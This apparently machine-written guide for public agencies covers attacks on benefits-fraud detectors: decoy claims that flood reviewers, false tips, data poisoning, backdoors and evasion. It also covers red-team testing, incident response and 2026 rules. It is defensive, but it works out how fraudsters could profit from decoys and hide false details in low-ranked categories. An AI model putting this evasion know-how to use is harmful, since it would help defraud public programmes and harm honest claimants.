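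The slower signals came months later. Insurance Journal's *California Suspends 1.4M Virus Unemployment Claims* (2021) reports that Bank of America, which issued the benefit cards, told lawmakers in December that it had found about 345,000 fraudulent claims worth about $2 billion. In January the state produced nearly 8 million tax forms for unemployment income. A timeline from the California Senate Republican Caucus (2024) records fears that many would go to victims of fraud, some of whom may have had no earlier warning. LAist (2021) reported that officials that month also put confirmed fraud since March 2020 at $11.4 billion or more, with other payments still under investigation.

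An agency that waits for confirmed losses will respond far too late. It should investigate when a fast signal changes and use slower signals to measure the damage.

### Flooding the reviewers

Attackers can also get claims past an effective detector by flooding its reviewers with work. *RADAMS* (2021) calls this an informational denial-of-service attack. Network monitoring is especially exposed, because its staff are already overloaded. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) estimates that a typical company's security centre may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, more than half of them false.

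Suppose staff in the running example can check 3,000 flags a month, slightly more than the usual 2,780. Attackers then file 2,000 decoys, claims designed to be flagged, which raises the total to 4,780. If staff check claims in random order and the agency pays the rest by default, the number of flagged frauds they stop is:

800 × 3,000 / 4,780 = 502

The agency pays the other 298, which adds $1.49 million to its monthly losses. If the decoys are also false claims for $5,000, it pays 745 of them and loses another $3.7 million.

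Decoys that earn nothing are a less certain investment. At $200 each, 2,000 of them cost $400,000. A ring responsible for a quarter of the flagged frauds would gain only about $373,000, because most of the benefit would go to other fraudsters. At $20 each, the decoys would cost $40,000, far less than the ring would gain.

The agency has several possible remedies:

| Response to 4,780 flags | Flagged frauds stopped | Main cost or weakness |
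|---|---|---|
| Check in random order | 502 | $1.49 million in extra losses |
| Rank by expected loss, with decoys that look minor | 800 | Attackers can change the decoys |
| Rank by expected loss, with decoys that look worse than the frauds | 288 | Staff check all the decoys first |
| Group the decoys into 100 linked sets | 779 | Honest people may share details |
| Hold every unchecked claim | 502, with 298 more on hold | 737 honest people also wait |
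| Pay for 1,780 extra checks | 800 | $89,000, if trained staff are available |

The expected loss on a claim is its probability of fraud multiplied by the payment. Ranking claims by expected loss works well against decoys for small amounts. But if attackers make all the decoys look riskier than the real frauds, staff use 2,000 checks on decoys and have only 1,000 left for the other 2,780 claims. The table's figure of 288 assumes that they check those claims in random order. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) notes that common methods of grouping and ranking alerts do not account for attackers adapting to them.

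A fixed ranking has the same problem. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system for US food assistance in which staff check the categories of error that cost the state most in earlier years. That order is sensible for finding honest mistakes, but a fraudster who knew it could put the false details in a low-ranked category. An agency could reserve perhaps a tenth of its checks for flags chosen at random, so that no type of claim is certain to escape review. The simulation also accounts for reviewers who fail to confirm a correct flag, which the table above does not.

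Grouping saves time when decoys share details. The figure of 779 is based on the assumption that staff can deal with each set of 20 decoys in the time three ordinary claims take. To keep its decoys from being grouped, a ring has to use different details for each one, which costs more. The agency should review linked claims together rather than refuse them all, since families and people in shelters also share addresses.

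Holding payment prevents immediate losses, but the backlog can outlast the attack. The agency can normally do only 220 extra checks a month, so clearing 1,780 held claims would take about eight months even if no more decoys arrived. In mid-2020, California's staff could process about 2,000 claims a day by hand but received an average of 24,000. The backlog reached 1.7 million in September. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, staff uncovered one fraud for every 500 claims they flagged for closer review. Most people in that queue were probably honest, so an agency can overload its reviewers even without decoys.

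On these figures, adding staff is the best remedy, but people recruited in a hurry may make more mistakes, and some may be malicious insiders. The agency should train reserve staff from other departments in advance. During a flood of claims, it could group linked claims, call in the reserve staff and hold the riskiest unchecked claims for a fixed period.

### Combining detectors when staff are scarce

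Amazon has the same problem with online orders. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that the company uses to combine the scores of several detectors and decide which orders staff should investigate.

FraudFox gives each detector a weight and updates the weights as Amazon learns which orders were fraudulent. It can also give recent outcomes more influence, so that the system gradually forgets old patterns. Orders close to the line between passing and investigation count for more, because fraudsters test the system and then tend to gather just below that line. If *D* is an order's distance from the line, its weight in the update is:

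β*e*^(−α*D*)

The constants α and β control how quickly the weight falls with distance and how large it is at the line.

The line itself comes from comparing the expected profit of passing an order with that of investigating it. Butler and colleagues pass an order if its probability of fraud, *s*, satisfies:

*s* < (*c* + *f* + *vm*) / (*v*(*m* + *d*) + *f*)

Here *v* is the price, *c* the cost of an investigation and *f* the cost of inconveniencing an honest customer. The profit margin is *m*, and *d* is the share of the price that Amazon loses if the order is fraudulent.

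A benefits agency makes no profit and loses the whole payment when a claim is fraudulent, so *m* is 0 and *d* is 1. The rule then becomes *s* < (*c* + *f*) / (*v* + *f*). If a review costs $50 and delay costs an honest claimant the equivalent of $100, the agency should pay a $5,000 claim without review only if its probability of fraud is below 2.9%. For a $500 claim, the limit is 25%.

This formula assumes that another reviewer is always available. During a flood, each check also prevents staff from checking something else, and the agency can add the value of that lost check to *c*. If this raises *c* to $500, the limit for a $5,000 claim rises to 11.8%. Amazon handles changes in capacity by calculating many settings in advance. For each one, it estimates the number of investigations and the amount of fraud caught per investigation, then discards any setting that another beats on both measures.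 When staff numbers change, a manager can immediately switch to a suitable setting.

The published evidence on FraudFox is limited. A chart from Amazon's live system shows visibly lower losses with FraudFox than without it, but Butler and colleagues give no amounts. They also tested it on artificial data with two detectors, one nearly perfect and one nearly useless, which swapped quality partway through. Losses jumped at the swap and stayed high with fixed weights. Both versions of FraudFox recovered, and the version that discarded old data recovered faster. The test shows that FraudFox can adjust when a detector fails, but not how it performs against fraudsters who adapt to FraudFox itself.

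Benefits agencies should be cautious about FraudFox's practice of giving extra weight to cases near the decision threshold, because agencies record missed frauds as honest claims. If a fraud ring's successful claims gather just below the threshold, those false labels would have the most influence. An agency that copies the method should give no weight to claims whose outcome is still unknown.

### Making honest people look guilty

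Some attackers want the detector to flag other people, perhaps to punish an individual, discredit the programme or keep reviewers busy. Someone could file claims that share an honest person's address or employer, so that a detector that looks at such links raises that person's score. False tips are simpler and require no knowledge of the detector.

An allegation can have serious consequences in child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, report that 56% of investigations after the score was introduced led to no child welfare service. The callers in those cases didn't necessarily lie, since a worried neighbour can be mistaken, but a social worker still visited each family.

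In the running example, 1,000 false tips a month would use a third of the reviewers' capacity if each tip triggered a check. The agency can reduce the harm by treating a tip as a reason to look at existing records, and by stopping a payment only when independent evidence supports the tip. Staff should group tips that probably come from one source, so that repeated messages from one person aren't counted as independent evidence. They should also record an unproven allegation as unproven.

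The agency can do similar damage by overreacting. Suppose it lowers the detector's threshold after an attack, which raises recall from 80% to 90% but doubles the false positive rate from 2% to 4%. The detector now flags another 1,980 honest claimants a month, almost as many as the decoys in the earlier flood, and total flags rise to 4,860. If staff still check only 3,000 in random order, they stop 556 frauds, compared with 800 before the change.

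California overreacted in a different way. In December 2020 a contractor scored nearly 10 million earlier claims, and the state suspended 1.1 million of them without notice. At least 600,000 of those were genuine, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, so at most 45% of the flags were right. That is still better than the 29% in the running example. The harm came mainly from suspending payments before anyone had checked the claims.

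ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts*, which gives a higher total of suspended accounts than the analysts did, reported that hundreds of thousands of people had gone at least a month without benefits. According to Lookout, officials told legislators that instructions for reactivating a claim went out about a week after the suspension and that verification should then take no more than three weeks. The California State Auditor (2021) warned that the department might be using ineffective fraud controls that delayed legitimate payments.

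### Do reviewers correct the detector or defer to it?

Human review is a poor safeguard if reviewers simply accept the score. The most direct evidence on fraud comes from *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), in which three professional analysts reviewed real transactions from an online retailer. Half the transactions were fraudulent, and all had scores in the uncertain range that the retailer normally sent for review.

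With only the transaction data, the analysts made the right decision 62% of the time. When they also saw the model's score, their accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as guessing, and they took 25% less time. With explanations of the score, accuracy was between 57% and 60%, though this improvement could have been chance. The study had three analysts and 200 transactions in each of the first two conditions, which is too few to show how much a score harms judgement. Scores near the threshold are also the least informative, but adaptive fraudsters tend to gather there, so the result is a good reason to test reviewers with and without the score.

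Other experiments have found much greater deference. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced readers were right 45.5% of the time, down from 82.3%, and inexperienced readers were right 19.8% of the time, down from 79.7%. In a security identification task, members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of cases and cadets at the West Point military academy in 3.9%, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

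The Allegheny hotline produced the opposite result. Because of a technical fault, staff saw some wrong risk scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues compared their decisions with the scores they should have seen. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 out of 20, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except in the top range. They could still see the original records and had learned to do the job without a score. Many of the errors were also small, and nobody was trying to make the records support the wrong score, as a fraudster would.

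Access to a score can also improve judgement. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly gave child protection workers access to an algorithm and found that child injuries fell by 29%. Workers also examined other information more effectively. But in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that caseworkers mostly disregarded mid-range scores and rarely changed a decision to match the algorithm. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) found that caseworkers in public employment agencies did respond to predictions, though not as the designers intended.

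Differences between the tasks may explain some of this disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of deference when experts did work that matched their real jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra work. Fraud reviewers are experts, but a flood of decoys leaves them less time to check the records. The decoys also make fraud rarer among the flagged cases, which could lead reviewers to dismiss real warnings, as false alarms can lead baggage screeners to do.

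An agency can reduce deference to the AI's score by having reviewers decide before they see it, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists as effective. According to the same paper, explanations can increase over-reliance, but tend to reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A useful explanation would therefore link to the employer's record, so the reviewer can confirm a discrepancy in seconds.

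DWP goes further with Universal Credit advances. Reviewers see no risk rating and aren't told that the model selected the case. DWP reports a median delay of one extra day for approved requests that the model had marked as high risk. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes similar arrangements for another DWP system, which the campaign group learned about only after a three-year investigation. An agency can hide the score and still rank its queue if the software shuffles each day's cases so that their order doesn't reveal the score.

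### What to do when an attack succeeds

The agency should decide in advance who can declare an incident and who will run each part of the response. In California, the department and Bank of America both froze accounts, then blamed each other, according to the Senate caucus's timeline. The response could follow these steps.

1. Preserve the evidence. Before anyone changes the system, staff should copy the model, its threshold, the training data, the recent claims and their scores, and the access logs. Engineers will need all of these to reproduce the attack.

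2. Contain the attack by removing what makes it profitable. California stopped automatically backdating claims under the federal programme, which had allowed a first payment of several thousand dollars. Fraudulent claims then fell dramatically, the Legislative Analyst's Office reports. The state also stopped allowing multiple claims at one address that month, so backdating may not explain the whole fall.

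3. Switch to a fallback that doesn't share the weakness. An older version of the detector may miss the same disguised claims. Simple rules, checks against employers' records and a larger random sample are safer choices, though slower. California held back at least 136,000 new claims for two weeks while it installed an identity check and worked on its backlog, according to *1.57 million claims unresolved* (2020). An agency that has rehearsed its fallback should be able to avoid such a long stop.

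4. Trace the affected decisions. If evasion began three months ago, the detector has missed about 1,800 frauds instead of the usual 600, at an extra cost of $6 million. Staff should search for claims that resemble the known attack, starting before its first confirmed case. They also need a list of honest people whom the attack or the emergency measures harmed.

5. Repair the data and the model. Staff should change doubtful "honest" labels to "unknown", remove planted records from the training data and retrain from a version that predates the attack. If the detector relied on a field that attackers could easily change, the agency should replace that field too.

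6. Retest before returning to normal. The repaired detector has to catch the original attack and new variations on it, without flagging many more honest people. Staff should test the permissions and the review queue as well, because the weakness may have been outside the model.

7. Reopen wrongly decided cases. The agency should contact people directly, pay what it owes and correct the fraud label. It shouldn't assume that those who fail to reply are guilty. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought California had overstated fraud in its regular programme partly because it counted people who hadn't confirmed their identity, some of whom had probably given up or had no benefits left to claim.

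Staff may need a supplier's help from the first step, so the supplier's contract should already require it to report incidents promptly. Neglecting the last step can cost the most. Australia's Robodebt system issued wildly inaccurate welfare debts between 2016 and 2020, without any attacker. After a court ruled the policy unlawful, the government agreed to a $1.8 billion settlement, according to Moynihan's *Robodebt*.

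### Retraining often or keeping a tested version

Frequent retraining helps a detector learn new kinds of fraud. It also makes the detector harder for attackers to study, because their earlier results go out of date. But Lunghi and colleagues warn that recent data can disproportionately influence a retrained model, which makes poisoning easier.

Late labels increase that risk. After the three-month attack described above, the newest data would contain 1,200 frauds labelled correctly and 1,800 frauds wrongly labelled honest. A model that gives more weight to recent data would also give more weight to those wrong labels.

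DWP retrains its advances model when performance falls significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. This gives testers a stable version to examine, but it relies on DWP noticing the fall, which it cannot do without the control group. FraudFox instead updates its weights automatically as results arrive.

A benefits agency can respond quickly to an attack without constantly retraining its model. It can keep a tested model in use and change the thresholds, the review rules and the weight given to each detector within agreed limits. Meanwhile, engineers can train a new version on older, better-checked labels and run it alongside the current one for a month without letting it affect payments.

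If the attack adds $2 million a month in losses and a temporary rule stops half of them, spending that month testing the new version costs the agency $1 million. Releasing it untested could cost more if it has learned from the attacker's claims or flags thousands of honest people. The temporary rule should have an expiry date because, as Lunghi and colleagues point out, defences reduce accuracy even when the threat isn't present. The agency should renew the rule only if someone shows that the attack is continuing.

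## Setting requirements and judging a supplier's evidence

An official who approves a new detector, or one repaired after an attack, usually relies on tests that other people ran. Suppliers choose which results to present, so the agency should specify the evidence it wants before it asks for bids.

### The evidence file

| Item | A useful answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Names the attackers, the fields each can change and the routes around the detector | Mentions only "hackers" |
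| Attacks tried | Lists each attack, who ran it, what they knew and how long they spent | The supplier ran one standard software package |
| Results per attack | Gives successes and attempts at the threshold the agency will use | A single "robustness score" |
| Cost to the attacker | Estimates the money, time and identities a successful attack needs | Counts only computer queries |
| Effect on honest people | Gives false positives, delays and failed checks for each group | Reports errors on fraud cases only |
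| Unresolved weaknesses | Lists attacks that still work and attacks nobody tried | "None known" |
| Conditions for retesting | Names the events that cancel the results | A certificate without a version number |

A low number of successful attacks can mean a strong detector or a weak test. In FraudBench, the number of valid evasions against one loan model ranged from under four to more than 2,800, depending on how the researchers ran the attack. To check the test, an official can ask the testers to run it with no limits on the attacker. An attacker who can change every field can turn a fraudulent claim into a copy of an honest one that passed, so the attack should succeed every time. If it succeeds only 60% of the time, the test is missing attacks, and it probably undercounts successful attacks under realistic limits too.

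Suppliers have the least reason to fill in the sixth row. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to tell operators about security threats they can't resolve. A supplier that lists three weaknesses, with a workaround for each, gives the official more to rely on than one that lists none. If nobody has tested how the detector handles claims with shared addresses, the official could approve it for six months on condition that staff review every claim linked to ten or more others, and could record who accepted the remaining risk.

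The results should expire when the supplier retrains the model, adds a data source or replaces an outside model that the system depends on. They should also expire after *quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it can run on a phone or camera. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this can add weaknesses that the original model didn't have, so testing only the full-size version isn't enough.

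These demands are harder for small companies to meet. Fatima argues in *Safeguarding AI* that new entrants are more exposed to attacks because they rely on other people's data and may have weaker infrastructure. An agency that wants small companies to bid could pay for the attack tests itself while holding every bidder to the same pass mark.

### Rewriting "99% accurate and robust"

Suppose a bidder describes its detector as "99% accurate and robust". An accuracy of 99% means 1,000 errors on the running example's 100,000 monthly claims. The detector could miss 200 frauds and flag 800 honest people, miss 600 and flag 400, or miss all 1,000 and flag nobody. The agency would lose $1 million, $3 million or $5 million a month to missed fraud, and the 99% figure would be true in each case. The agency can't check whether the detector is "robust", because the bidder hasn't specified an attacker,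 attack or limit.

The official could ask the bidder to replace the claim with a statement like this:

> At the proposed threshold, version 4.2 catches an estimated 80% of fraud and flags 2% of honest claims. The estimate comes from claims the agency chose, including a random audit of unflagged ones, and the supplier used none of them in training. An independent team with full knowledge of the model tried to disguise 400 frauds the detector had caught. The team changed only the fields on the agency's list, spent up to $2,000 per claim and found a valid disguise for 30. Nobody tested linked claims or poisoned labels. These results will no longer apply once the supplier retrains the model.

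The agency can now calculate its losses under attack. If 30 of the 400 frauds escape, recall under attack is 80% × 0.925 = 74%, and the monthly loss is $1.3 million, give or take about $100,000. That is within the $1.5 million the officials decided the programme could tolerate. The agency can also run the 30 disguised claims through the detector on its own and ask for the records of the 370 failed attempts.

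### What no supplier can promise

Many defences against attacks on machine learning are supported by experiments rather than mathematical proof, and researchers have a long record of breaking them. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences by designing attacks for them.

Three types of defence have held up better, but each has a drawback. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data. *Randomised smoothing* adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer. This guarantees that a small enough change to the input can't alter the result, but typically for only some inputs. *Formal verification* proves mathematically how a model will behave within set limits, but it takes a lot of computation and doesn't yet scale to large models.

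Even a valid guarantee may not cover the attack that matters. Suppose a supplier proves that no change smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation can alter the detector's decision on a claim. If claimants' stated earnings have a standard deviation of $20,000, the guarantee covers overstatements under $5,000, but a claimant can overstate by $10,000 just as easily. An official should therefore ask for the largest change covered, in dollars, and the share of fraudulent claims to which the guarantee applies.

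A separate tool that spots attacks doesn't avoid the problem, because Tramèr has shown that detecting altered inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. Backdoors may be even harder to detect. Vassilev and colleagues describe theoretical work by Goldwasser and colleagues on backdoors that no buyer could detect, though these may not be practical. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a finding that if a language model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour.

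They still consider testing worthwhile, because it can close many routes of attack and make the rest too much effort for some attackers. A supplier can therefore promise to run specified tests, report the results honestly and repair faults by a deadline. No supplier can honestly promise that the detector will resist every attack. An agency that accepts such a promise may neglect the random audits and outside records that limit the damage when the detector fails.

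Vassilev and colleagues also recommend judging a defence on all its effects together, since greater resistance to attack can reduce accuracy and fairness. Consider three bids:

| Bid | Honest claims flagged | Monthly loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | $1.5 million |
| B | 3% | $1.0 million |
| C | 3% | $1.5 million |

The official can reject C, because A is better on one measure and equal on the other. The choice between A and B is a policy decision, because B would save $500,000 more than A in each month of attack but flag 990 more honest people every month.

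### Who should attack the system

| Red team | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | Knows the programme, its staff and past frauds | May share the designers' assumptions, and may lack specialist skills |
| Supplier | Has full access to the model during development | Can lose the contract by reporting failures |
| Independent | Has less stake in the result | Costs more and has to learn how the programme works |

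Vassilev and colleagues want the people who propose a defence to try to break it, but observe that this is slow and difficult, so evaluations are often weak. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills but doesn't require them.

The agency can use all three testers. The supplier attacks the model while building it, when faults are cheapest to fix. An independent team then runs the test that approval depends on. After approval, the agency's own staff can repeat the successful attacks whenever the system changes and add disguises they have seen in real cases. The agency should choose and pay the independent team, because a supplier that pays could replace a team that finds too many faults. The fee should be the same whether the detector passes or fails.

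During bidding, the agency can run each bidder's model on a locked-down computer with the agency's own test claims. The bidder never sees the claims, so it can't train on them, and the agency never receives the model files. The winning supplier should then give the independent team full access to the model under a confidentiality agreement. The agency has to get this access written into the contract before signing, because the supplier has little reason to grant it later. The confidentiality agreement should protect the supplier's designs without letting the supplier suppress results or keep them from auditors.

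Testers also need written permission, because breaking into a computer without it is a crime in the US, the UK and many other countries. It should list the systems, accounts, dates and permitted methods, and name someone who can stop the test at any hour. The agency can't give permission on behalf of a cloud company or a bank, so the testers need separate consent for any system those organisations own. Testers should submit false claims to a test copy of the system. If they have to use the live system, lawyers should approve the test first, and the agency should mark the claims so that they aren't paid or added to the training data.

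A list of disguises that work is as useful to a fraudster as to the agency, so staff should keep it in restricted storage, away from the general procurement file, and give the supplier the details it needs for repairs. The official needs the success rates and the remaining risks, but not the altered claims. ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a policy on how outsiders can report faults they find.

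### What the rules require in late 2026

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses these attacks more explicitly than any other law. It requires *high-risk* systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the systems must include measures against poisoned training data, tampered components and inputs designed to make a model err. Suppliers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

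The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. It also includes remote face recognition and several police uses, such as assessing the reliability of evidence. Checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity are excluded. The Act is less clear about fraud detection. The credit-scoring category exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and the preamble says that systems for tax and customs authorities' administrative proceedings shouldn't count as law enforcement. A benefits detector whose score affects payments is probably high-risk. An agency might claim the exception for systems that only prepare a case for a human, but that exception doesn't cover systems that profile individuals.

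None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The British government's code of practice on AI cyber security is voluntary. It is one of two documents on which the ETSI standard EN 304 223 builds, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it. The standard binds a supplier only if a contract or law requires it. Its scope specifically mentions systems with deep neural networks, so an agency buying a detector based on decision trees should state in the contract that the standard applies.

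The US equivalent is unfinished. NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls for government computers and is writing *overlays* that adapt it to AI. NIST (2026) issued an outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January, planned a full draft by the end of June and expects to complete the series in 2027 if resources allow. The October update of NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still lists the January outline as the latest document for predictive AI. NIST says organisations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. The outline's two examples are machine maintenance and recruitment. AI used in recruitment has similar weaknesses to AI used for benefits, because strangers submit the data and the model learns from later outcomes.

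The project's new name follows an executive order of 29 September. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) explains that federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" in most official documents. Existing contracts keep their wording, so suppliers and auditors should search for both terms.

Two memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget bind federal agencies. The first, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for high-impact AI. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* reports that these practices include testing before use to simulate expected real-world outcomes. The second, M-25-22, covers solicitations issued after 1 October 2025, except for national security purchases. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for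 Federal Agencies*, agencies should decide at the outset whether a purchase involves high-impact AI and, if it does, apply appropriate testing throughout. Because the required testing need only be "appropriate", an agency could test a detector on ordinary claims without testing it against attacks.

For language models, a December 2025 memorandum also directs agencies to obtain documents on a model's training, risks and benchmark scores, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Since 19 October 2026, new solicitations from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, have included a clause on protecting government data. The clause applies only if a language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and receives or produces government data, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language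 Model Procurements* (2026). It would cover a tool that summarises case files, but not an ordinary fraud detector.

The clause requires contractors to report security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them and to provide an audit trail of the system's recorded steps, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The government may also run automated assessments of the model for safety and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. An agency could use these assessments to test for prompt injection. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that contractors may be responsible for models they don't control, so they need their own suppliers to tell them about changes and incidents.

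| Rule | Evasion and poisoning | Testing | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Measures against both, where appropriate | Tests against measures and thresholds set in advance | Yes, for listed high-risk uses from December 2027 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Design to withstand attacks; checks on data; records of public training data | Security tests before release and before use; new tests recommended after major updates | Only through a contract or law |
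| NIST outline for predictive AI | Proposed checks on inputs and on the origin of components | Proposed threat modelling and penetration tests | No |
| M-25-21 | Agency chooses which attacks to consider | Required before use of high-impact AI | Yes, on federal agencies |
| GSA clause | Covers incidents and data handling | Government may run its own assessments | Yes, in GSA contracts that include it |

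None of these rules sets a maximum loss under attack or a minimum recall on disguised claims. An agency that wants either has to write it into the contract.

### Do agencies test for attacks?

Miller says that most government agencies don't test for backdoors, but she cites no source or count. Some agencies do test against other kinds of attack. DHS pays people to try to fool face and document checks, and its undercover investigators have carried mock weapons through airport checkpoints. GAO, the federal auditor, has run similar tests, and reported in 2014 that its investigators had obtained subsidised health insurance for 11 of 12 invented applicants on the federal marketplace.

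These tests covered identity checks, checkpoints and enrolment controls, but not poisoned data or backdoors in a model that scores claims. Vassilev and colleagues mention TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, but research on detection methods doesn't show that agencies use them. Miller's claim is plausible because an agency can follow the federal rules without testing for backdoors, but the claim is still an informed opinion.

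An auditor could check with little effort whether Miller is right that most agencies have not tested their fraud detectors for backdoors. The auditor would choose 20 agencies at random and ask each for a dated report of such a test on a detector in use. If half of all agencies had run these tests, the chance of finding five or fewer among the 20 would be only about 2%, so a result that low would be strong evidence that Miller is right. The auditor should also read the reports, since a scan that detects only visual patterns would be of little use on benefit claims.

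Miller proposes that agencies have red teams try to evade, poison and copy every federal fraud detector before use and at regular intervals afterward. She also wants contracts to include continuous updating, retraining and attack tests as part of the service instead of as an expensive extra. She gives no costs. In the running example, three testers working 30 days at $2,000 a day each would cost roughly $180,000, or $360,000 for two tests a year. Repeating saved attacks after each monthly retraining might take ten working days each time, which would add $240,000 a year.

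The annual total of $600,000 would pay for itself if, once every 40 months, it ended an attack costing $2 million a month one month sooner. This assumes the agency fixes the flaws the testers find. A full test after every monthly retraining would cost $2.16 million a year, and because each test would take about six weeks, the next version would arrive before the testers had finished.

Continuous updating therefore conflicts with thorough testing. It could also let an attacker's false records into the model sooner. Miller herself notes that each change to a fraud detector may set off privacy and fairness reviews. A contract could resolve much of this by letting the supplier retrain as often as it likes but release a new version only after it passes tests against the saved attacks and the checks on honest claims. Larger changes, such as a new data source, would need a full test.

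Putting the tests in the main contract keeps an agency from cutting them when money is short, but it may also leave the supplier testing its own product. The agency could fund the system and the tests from the start, and hire an independent team to run the tests under a separate contract. Such a team may be hard to find. Miller reports that the expertise is concentrated in academic laboratories and a few security companies. Several agencies could share one team, which would also learn which attacks work across programmes.
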